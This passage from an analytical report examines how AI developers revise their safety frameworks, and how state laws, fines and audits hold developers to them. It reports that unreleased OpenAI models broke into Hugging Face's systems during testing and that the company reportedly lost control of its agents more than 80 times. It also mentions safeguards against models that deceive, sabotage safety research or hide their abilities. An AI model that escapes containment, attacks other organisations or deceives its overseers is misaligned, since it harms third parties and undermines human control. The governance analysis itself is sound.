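| 3.0, February 2026 | Replaced the unconditional promise of adequate safeguards with company plans, public goals and risk reports | Restructuring, with a large loosening |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause | Mostly clarification |
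| 3.2, April 2026 | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tightening |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Restructuring |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Required Anthropic to disclose that it has redacted a report. Let it limit the full version to 200 or more employees instead of all cleared staff | Mixed |

Version 2.2 was a small revision that narrowed the ASL-3 safeguards in the same month that Anthropic put them into use. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of users gaining access to an unprotected model, and that the few employees able to steal one hardly affected the risk. That may be right, but a company that had found the insider requirement too expensive would make the same argument, and Anthropic didn't have to convince anyone outside the company before the change took effect.

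Since version 3.0, most of the rules Anthropic has tightened concern procedure, such as who picks the reviewers and what the company must disclose, while most of those it has loosened concern what it must achieve before it goes ahead. The Paris Agreement similarly combines firm procedure with softer content.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, opened by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risks at an acceptable level. The commitment depended on the capabilities of Anthropic's own models, not on what anyone else did.

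Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It has also stopped listing specific controls for future safety levels, and instead asks what kind of argument a developer would have to make that its model is safe.

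Anthropic's recommendations for developers differ considerably from its own plans. For AI that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new biological weapons, it recommends protections strong enough that even a well-funded team would be unlikely to steal the model or get round its restrictions. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as the current ASL-3 ones to a wider range of uses, study the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share what it learns with policymakers.

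The rewrite also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, alignment (making models behave as intended), safeguards and policy, and publicly grade its own progress. Its new Risk Reports must cover the danger that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic defends a decision largely by arguing that rivals pose similar risks anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Trust must then explicitly approve the report. Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important.

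Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite:

1. The thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also left the answer unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
2. Governments had not acted. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade them and other companies to impose safeguards together, but policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
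3. One company might be unable to meet the higher safety levels at all. As an example, Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which describes its top security standard, SL5, as "currently not possible."

All three stem from the collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this had not yet happened.

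The SL5 example is weaker than it looks. Anthropic now recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at SL4, one level lower, for both novel weapons and automated AI research. The old policy left its higher levels largely undefined, so Anthropic could have set them at SL4 and kept the promise until it proved impossible. Anthropic says it rejected definitions that would make compliance easy because they would have undermined the spirit of the policy, but a standard could have been well short of impossible without being easy. The argument about rivals explains the change better, and it is the one Harstad's theory would predict. Anthropic reports that it met ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost, whereas the promise it gave up might have become expensive while rivals paid nothing.

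In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) welcome the rewrite's roadmap and reports, though both still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. They also worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. On balance, they prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep.

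A stronger objection comes from the Seoul text. Its last resort has no exception for careless rivals, so it is hard to reconcile with a policy that lets Anthropic go ahead because others have. Anthropic could reply that the signatories set their own thresholds, but this would only confirm how little the text requires.

Version 3.0 can't attract new participants the way weaker terms do in Harstad's membership model. Other developers could already write whatever framework they liked, so the revision did not make it easier for them to take part. Anthropic's best hope of influencing them is that they copy the reports and the roadmap.

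The roadmap has a mild ratchet, in that Anthropic says it will strive not to make a goal less ambitious merely because it failed to reach it. On 2 April 2026, just over five weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had met two of its goals by launching its research projects on unusual approaches to security and finishing an internal report on data retention. It then set more detailed goals for the projects. Launching a project is much easier than making a model secure, so a high score on the roadmap could reflect easy goals, which is the doubt that Downs and colleagues raised about treaties with high compliance.

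### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

The only full revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework so far also strengthened some commitments and weakened others. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for safeguards. A model with "High" capability now needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. But OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and added the clause about rivals.

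The analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to models that misbehave inside the company. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not specify how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected to the removal of persuasion from the framework. The earlier version had reserved its highest level for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

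In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. The incident raised the question of who decides when a model has crossed a threshold in OpenAI's public safety framework, which only OpenAI could apply. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI said that the model appeared to meet the framework's Critical criteria for cybersecurity. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, agreed, because the system had worked on its own over a weekend and combined several previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions.

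On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. By then, OpenAI had concluded that a different model, Astra, might also have reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) commits the company only to "evolve" the framework and gives no date.

OpenAI does not appear to have issued the rewrite of its Preparedness Framework by mid-November 2026. In late September, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. OpenAI's list of announcements, *Safety*, includes new tools and models up to 9 November but no new Preparedness Framework. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI's 18 November account of how it now reviews models, contains no announcement of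 one either.

Meanwhile, OpenAI changed its practices a great deal. It paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on models it intended to release. It also cut frontier training off from the live internet and held back the model GPT-6.1 Astra. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company admitted that it had never monitored the model that escaped. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

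This is more demanding safety work than most revisions of a framework have produced, and OpenAI did it without a new framework. The break-in probably raised the default, since the company had just seen what weak containment could do to it and to others. Rivals can take some reassurance from the new practices, but they can't count on them, because OpenAI could drop a practice that isn't in its framework without publishing a weaker pledge.

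### Measuring the retreat

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of outside experts to grade AI companies. The table shows the results from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, beside the overall grades from the previous winter.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
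| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | – | F | F |

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), four of the eight companies with an earlier grade did worse, and only Meta improved. The institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

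The grades do not measure that weakening directly. Anthropic kept its overall grade in the period when it gave up its main promise, and Meta's grade rose although the institute lists it among the companies that retreated. Safety frameworks are one of six areas the panel grades and account for four of the 37 indicators, so progress elsewhere can hide a weaker pledge. The panel also judges how good a company's practices are, not how far its new text departs from the old one. The claim that companies retreated is based on the institute's comparison of particular commitments. Anthropic's texts support this claim, as do parts of OpenAI's 2025 revision.

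DeepSeek and Mistral, which each received an F for their frameworks, matter as much as the companies that retreated from their commitments, because a developer that has promised almost nothing can still trigger the clauses that allow others to weaken their promises.

The limited evidence on whether companies keep their pledges is not very favourable. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) summarises the institute's previous index, which covered eight companies and found that their practices fell short of their public commitments. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute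 the access they had agreed to. The companies signed new commitments at Seoul less than a month later.

The companies in the Bletchley case would be in breach if they had promised access by a certain date, but because their promise was vague, they can say that the access is still coming. An index can expose such a gap, and five companies evidently cared enough about their grades to answer the institute's survey for the first time in 2025. Experiments with graded players suggest that grading raises what people promise more reliably than what they do.

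### When a weaker pledge is a correction

Companies sometimes loosen a requirement because it did not work, rather than to back away from their commitments. They wrote their first frameworks before anyone had much experience testing for catastrophic risks.

Anthropic's first year under its safety framework led it to revise a pledge. It had promised full evaluations every three months, and in 2024 it admitted to finishing one set three days late. It said the deadline had pushed its teams to test often instead of testing well, and it extended the interval to six months. It also admitted that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for eliciting a model's abilities, and that it could not show the safety margin it had promised in one area because nobody knew how to predict such margins with confidence. The delay was minor, and keeping the three-month rule might have made the tests less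 useful, even if they were on time.

Freedom to revise can also make first pledges bolder, as in the earlier example of a country learning about its costs. A strict ban on weakening pledges might have led Anthropic to promise less in 2023, or other companies to publish nothing. Some of the benefit of Anthropic's early policy remains even though the original promise is gone. Anthropic credits the policy with speeding up its work on filters that block dangerous requests, and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within a few months.

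But the argument works only if revisions follow what a developer learns rather than what is convenient, and the threshold for automated AI research shows how hard these are to tell apart. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, while conceding that this was becoming harder to rule out and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. There was a real case for changing a threshold that nobody could apply with confidence, but this one was also about to become binding.

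Anthropic has redefined the threshold twice since then. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if automating research doubles the pace of AI progress. Doubling is a demanding standard, because if a normal year brought a ninefold gain, a doubled pace would mean an 81-fold gain. In July 2026 Anthropic added that progress at the usual pace would not cross the threshold, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. This is sensible, since the company wants to detect an acceleration that feeds on itself. But the same threshold also determines when a model counts as "highly capable," and so when Anthropic must consider delaying for safety or submit a heavily redacted report to outside review. A narrower definition postpones those duties too, and the policy lets Anthropic adopt one with only its own board's approval.

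## What holds a developer to its own framework

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union regulates the same companies differently. The strength of each law depends on who would notice a failure, who could act on it, what consequences the company would face, and whether the law covers weakening a framework or only violating it.

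### The duty to publish and comply

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These developers must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, chooses safeguards, protects unreleased models from theft and uses outside assessors. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

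According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share a core template. The EU's AI Act instead directly requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies can choose to sign a Code of Practice, whose safety chapter explains how to meet that duty.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
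|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Regular review | At least yearly | At least yearly | At least yearly | At least yearly |
| Notice of a material change | Public, with reasons, within 30 days | Public, with reasons, within 30 days | Public, with reasons, within 30 days | To the EU's AI Office within five business days |
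| Who can act | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's legislature originally set the RAISE Act's maximum fines at $10 million and $30 million. Later amendments cut them to $1 million and $3 million and delayed enforcement until 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

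California's legislators made similar cuts before passing SB 53. According to an official analysis for the Legislature, they lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, and exempted misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a State Assembly analysis.

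Officials in all three states therefore depend heavily on what developers tell them. In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident puts lives in imminent danger. It also sends summaries of its risk assessments for models it uses internally to the state, but these stay confidential, so outside groups cannot check them against the published framework.

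### Fines and revenue

The American fines are tiny for a leading developer. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every eight minutes and $3 million in less than half an hour. Even for the smallest developer that SB 53 fully covers, with revenue of $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU maximum would be nearly $2 billion on revenue of $65 billion, but the Commission uses revenue from the previous financial year, which is lower for a fast-growing company.

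A fine deters a breach only if the expected penalty exceeds what the developer gains from the breach, so the fine is better compared with that gain than with revenue. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $65 billion, or $1.25 billion a week, could release a model a week early by skipping some tests. If 1% of that revenue depends on the new model, skipping the tests brings in an extra $12.5 million. With a one in four chance of a $1 million fine, the expected penalty is $250,000. At the same odds, the fine would have to exceed $50 million to deter the developer by itself.

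The same fine could easily deter a developer from filing a report late if preparing it on time would cost $100,000. State penalties are therefore better suited to making developers publish documents than to making them delay releases.

The comparison also leaves out harms to a company that no statute caps. A lawsuit can expose internal emails, and a finding that a company broke its own safety rules could drive away customers and staff. SB 53 also caps the penalty for each violation, not the total, so the total would depend on how a court counted violations.

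### The first alleged breach

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, this was the first launch the company treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but applied the associated safeguards as a precaution.

The safeguards that OpenAI's framework called for at this level included special ones against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release, and alleged that it had therefore broken SB 53.

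OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report for the new model, it had tried to clarify that it intended the extra safeguards only for models that combined high cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the new model lacked that ability.

California does not appear to have taken any public enforcement action over the release, so the allegation remains untested. An outside group found the discrepancy by comparing two public documents, which it could not have done without the law's duty to publish. Only the attorney general could take the matter further under SB 53, and he would have had to persuade a court that OpenAI had misread its own ambiguous sentence. The good-faith exemption might not have protected OpenAI, because it covers a company's statements about its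 compliance, not a failure to comply.

The case also shows that caution can get a developer into trouble. OpenAI could have declined to treat the model as High, since it lacked definitive evidence. Its critics would then have had to prove that the model had crossed the threshold, which is much harder than pointing out a missing safeguard. A company that expects such complaints may hesitate to apply its strictest category when it is unsure.

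### The incentive to promise less

A law that punishes companies for breaking promises they wrote themselves gives them a reason to write weaker ones. Suppose a developer expects to complete between 60 and 100 safety tests before its next release, with every number equally likely. It cannot control the number, because the tests depend on a few outside specialists. Each test it promises earns it $50,000 worth of customer trust, so without a penalty it promises 100.

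Suppose the state fines the developer if it falls short. Each further test it promises raises the chance of a fine by 2.5 percentage points. If the fine is $1 million, each further promise costs $25,000 on average, and the developer still promises 100 tests. If the fine is $3 million, each further promise costs $75,000 on average, and the developer promises only 60. It carries out 80 tests on average in every case, so the higher fine weakens the framework without increasing testing.

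The result changes if the developer can buy any missing tests, say for $20,000 each. Under either fine, it then does better to promise 100 tests and buy the 20 or so it lacks on average. The law now raises the amount of testing, because buying the missing tests costs less than paying the fine.

Punishing breaches therefore works best for promises that a company can always keep with reasonable effort, such as running a named test or publishing a report. It works badly for promises of outcomes that nobody can guarantee, such as a model never escaping its test environment. A developer might still make such a promise if only its reputation were at stake, but hesitate if breaking it could lead to a lawsuit.

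Vague wording makes a commitment harder to enforce in both cases. A promise of "appropriate testing" may earn almost as much trust as a promise of 100 tests, and nobody can prove that the company broke it. Ambiguity has already helped OpenAI defend itself, although nothing suggests that it wrote the sentence with a lawsuit in mind.

A developer can also divide its promises between documents, as OpenAI does with its Frontier Governance Framework and its Preparedness Framework. This can be innocent, since regulators want particular information in a particular form, but it would also let a company keep its more ambitious promises out of the document it is legally required to follow. SB 53 partly limits this by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them.

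### Minimum content, reasons and auditors

Legislators can respond by specifying what a framework must contain. The three state laws do this mainly by listing subjects it must cover. A developer has to describe its thresholds and safeguards, so a general statement of intent is not enough, but the developer decides how strict they are. It can make them less strict and still comply, as long as it follows the new version and explains the change.

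The EU Code goes further. Signatories must cover four kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define levels of risk, explain which are acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. At least once a year, they must assess whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. A company that does not sign the Code must still show the European Commission by other means that it meets the AI Act's requirements.

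The EU AI Act applies even when a developer weakens its framework, because the duty to reduce serious risks comes from the Act and not from the framework. A developer that weakened its safeguards too far could violate the Act while still following its own framework. The Commission can demand information, conduct its own evaluation of the model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the market. But developers still propose their own definition of acceptable risk, and the Commission has to be willing to reject it. The Commission's power to fine developers dates only from August 2026, so there is little experience of how it will use that power.

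The American laws address downward revision mainly by requiring developers to give reasons. A developer therefore cannot quietly delete a commitment, and giving a false reason could itself break the law. However, nobody has to accept the reason, and the public may not see it until 30 days after the change. Anthropic's own policy is stricter because it allows no such delay.

From 2028, Illinois law will require large developers to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance", according to DLA Piper (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that a company that qualifies as a large developer later gets 90 days before the duty applies. With these audits, the state will no longer have to rely entirely on a company's own account or on what watchdogs can work out from public documents.

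A compliance audit does not establish whether the framework itself is good, and a vaguer framework makes the audit easier to pass. An auditor might push the developer to be more specific by refusing to certify promises it cannot test. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and would presumably prefer one who asks for less. An audit seems most useful for detecting failures like the one the Midas Project alleged, where the framework required a particular safeguard and someone with access could check whether it was in place.

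### What California did after the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a harder test of SB 53 than the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Citing Politico, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. The late decision to count some incidents only if they cause harm probably helps explain this. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury.

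In August OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked California to extend it to models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. No company could remove this minimum requirement by revising its framework.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November without waiting for an amendment, using two older and more general laws against unfair competition and public nuisances. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how safely it tested its models and of failing to follow "its own internal policies". It also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company obstructed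 the investigation.

OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also denied that OpenAI had stonewalled the state and said it had found no other incident as severe (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026).

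According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, no court has yet ruled on the claims. The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000, but it could be far larger if the court counted every customer who saw a misleading assurance.

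The other remedies probably matter more. California wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and the court to order changes in how the company works. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that a judge could require better monitoring and other safeguards, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement might prevent that account from emerging.

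The claim that OpenAI misled the public depends on what it promised, so a company that had promised less would be less exposed to it. This gives developers a reason to be vague. A vague framework would be no defence against the nuisance claim, which depends on whether OpenAI's conduct endangered the public. If that claim succeeds, California will have a way to act against a developer that has weakened its safeguards without breaking any promise. But it will have acted against OpenAI only after an attack had occurred and another company had discovered it.

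The state may also have a promise from OpenAI that the company cannot rewrite alone. *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Shopifreaks' summary of another Politico report, describes a binding agreement that OpenAI signed when Bonta cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model. Bonta could demand these because OpenAI needed his approval for the restructuring, and regulators will not often have that leverage.

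### Checks that do not depend on a fine

An outside reviewer of a developer's risk report can notice weak reasoning that a compliance audit would miss. But Anthropic's policy requires this review only in limited cases, and the reviewer cannot stop a release, so the main consequence of a bad review is embarrassment for the company. If the company asks about changes to its policy, a reviewer could also point out that a new version is weaker.

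In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting third-party evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who are present during training could detect problems much earlier than a yearly auditor, including problems in unreleased models. They would also be well placed to judge whether a threshold had become inconvenient shortly before the company redefined it. Their influence will depend on whether they can publish their findings without the company's permission and whether the company can remove them. Both commitments are voluntary, so a developer could weaken this check as it could any other pledge.

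Employees can detect failures that no outsider knows to look for. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. The statute excludes contractors, though they may see the same problems. Illinois has added further internal reporting duties.

Whistleblowers can also make the duty to give reasons more effective. A developer might say it dropped a test because the test was unreliable, while its staff know the test was delaying a release. The revision would be lawful, but the published reason could be a misleading statement, and an employee may be the only person able to prove it.

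The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 adds the least constraint. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and with Greg Brockman for OpenAI. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles under which the companies voluntarily accept "robust internal controls". Press accounts of the signing also mention an external auditor and a board committee. These could help detect failures, but the accord has no legal force and no penalty for a company that ignores it. Its main value may be to make it harder for the signatories to object in principle when a state requires an audit.

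### Whether the state laws will last

Congress could override the state laws, but by early December 2026 it had not. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the main attempts to override state laws since then have been an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

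The most important bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator who has proposed a similar law in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

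As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November, however, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would set a federal minimum and allow more protective state laws to remain in force. She had not published the full text by the end of the month.

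*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, starting in January 2027. This makes Congress more likely to set a federal minimum than to override state laws completely, although Trump could veto a minimum.

The choice of federal rule matters most for the Illinois audit, because the audit does not begin until 2028. Under the July text, a developer could have argued that an audit starting that late was a new obligation. Under a federal minimum, the audit would remain in force unless Congress required something at least as strict. Illinois has already planned for that possibility. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a state agency must identify federal rules that are equivalent to the state's own or stricter, so that developers can satisfy both by complying with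 the federal ones.

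## Making AI safety pledges depend on one another

The American state laws can hold a developer to its own framework, but they do not link one company's framework to another's. A developer that adds a safeguard has no assurance that its rivals will do the same. This matters more in AI than in climate policy, because a company that spends time and money on safety may lose business to companies that don't.

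### How competition lowers pledges

Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so they could negotiate a package more easily than 195 governments. But they have less time. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites METR's finding that the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double 15 times during one of the Paris Agreement's five-year commitment periods, so that timetable would be far too slow for AI.

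AI developers also compete directly, so one that holds back a model for testing may lose customers, staff and investors to a rival that doesn't wait. In the two-country example, A's extra effort is a burden on A and helps B, but B takes nothing from A by doing less. Climate policy can have this competitive effect too, for instance when factories move to countries with laxer rules.

An illustration of this reference's own adds this competition to the two-country example. Developers A and B each choose an extra safety effort *x* beyond the default, and developer *i* gains

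*U*<sub>i</sub> = *x*<sub>j</sub> − *x*<sub>i</sub>²/2 − *k*(*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*<sub>j</sub>)

Here *k*, the competitive penalty, is how much a developer loses to its rival for each unit by which its effort exceeds the rival's. The default is also a minimum, because customers would not accept less.

Suppose the developers pledge separately and then vote, as in Harstad's game. If A cuts its pledge by a small amount *ε*, its own cost falls by *xε* and it wins *kε* from B. B loses (1 + *k*)*ε*, and A gives that loss a weight of *w*. A stops cutting when *x* + *k* = *w*(1 + *k*), so each pledges

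*x* = *w* − *k*(1 − *w*)

| Competitive penalty (*k*) | Pledge-and-review, *w* = 1/2: pledge | Gain each | Joint bargaining: pledge | Gain each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

When *k* is 1, pledge-and-review achieves nothing, even with a weight of 1/2.

If the developers bargain over a package, both pledge 1 regardless of *k*, because each gains whatever the other loses through competition, and these gains and losses cancel when both raise their effort by the same amount. Under pledge-and-review, A counts everything it would lose to B but only half of what B would gain, so it treats the transfer as a net loss.

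The penalty also increases the gain from cheating. If both developers have promised 1, one that secretly does nothing saves 0.5 and takes *k* from its rival. With *k* at 1, it gains 1.5, three times as much as without competition, and still loses only 0.5 in each later period if cooperation ends. The promise therefore holds only if the discount factor is at least 0.75, compared with 0.5 without competition. Competition makes a joint pledge more valuable but harder to keep. The example leaves out how anyone would verify that developers kept the pledge.

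The example also treats the developers as equals. If a safeguard burdens a small company more than a large one, equal pledges may not suit both, and unequal pledges bring back the penalty. A decisive lead would be a more serious problem. If a company expects whichever developer automates AI research first to stay ahead permanently, it may think it will never need its rivals' cooperation again, so the threat of losing it won't deter the company.

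The minimum effort that customers insist on also matters. Without that requirement, developers with a *k* of 1 and no agreement would each cut their effort to one unit below the minimum, so pledges that only preserved it would be an improvement.

Finally, some developers may stay out of the agreement. Suppose there are three developers, and each one's penalty depends on the gap between its effort and its rivals' average effort. If all three take part, they pledge 2 each. If one stays at its default and *k* is 1, the other two will agree on only 0.5 each.

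### Conditions a company can write for itself

A company can make its own pledge depend on what its rivals do without negotiating a package deal. A clause like OpenAI's, which lets it relax some requirements if a rival's safeguards are weaker, limits the competitive disadvantage of keeping the pledge and may discourage the rival from relaxing first. But someone has to check which safeguards the rival actually uses, and a mistake can lead one company after another to relax its own. If a company has four rivals and a 10% chance each year of wrongly concluding that a given rival has relaxed, it has a 34% chance of at least one false alarm that year. The clause would be safer if the exception expired unless the company reconfirmed that the rival's safeguards were weaker.

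Matching a stricter pledge works in the opposite direction. If A promises to match whatever B pledges, B does best by pledging 1 for any value of *k*, because it knows A will follow. Only one of them has to make the promise. Partial matching is much weaker. If A matches only half of B's pledge and *k* is 1, B pledges nothing. Matching can also fail because each company waits for the other to start, or because nobody can tell which of two safeguards is stricter. A rival might also announce an expensive safeguard that it doesn't use.

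Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that companies already match one another without promising to. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In the example, this effect would make *k* negative, because a developer's extra effort would win staff from its rivals. At *k* = −0.5 and *w* = 1/2, each developer would pledge 0.75.

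This is Amodei's own account of his company's influence. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think doing so will get them hired. He also objects that Anthropic's effort to stay in the lead encourages others to race on capabilities as well as safety.

A company can also promise to act if enough others do. Felstead reports that Anthropic said in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A conditional promise removes the risk of going first, but someone has to decide which companies count and check that each has slowed down or paused. If every company makes the same promise, they may all wait for one another. Requiring all of them to join gives each a veto, while a lower threshold lets the companies that stay out gain ground on the rest.

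The condition also has to be clear. In its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and assist it instead. Presumably OpenAI would decide whether a rival met that description, so other companies can't rely on the promise.

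### If-then commitments

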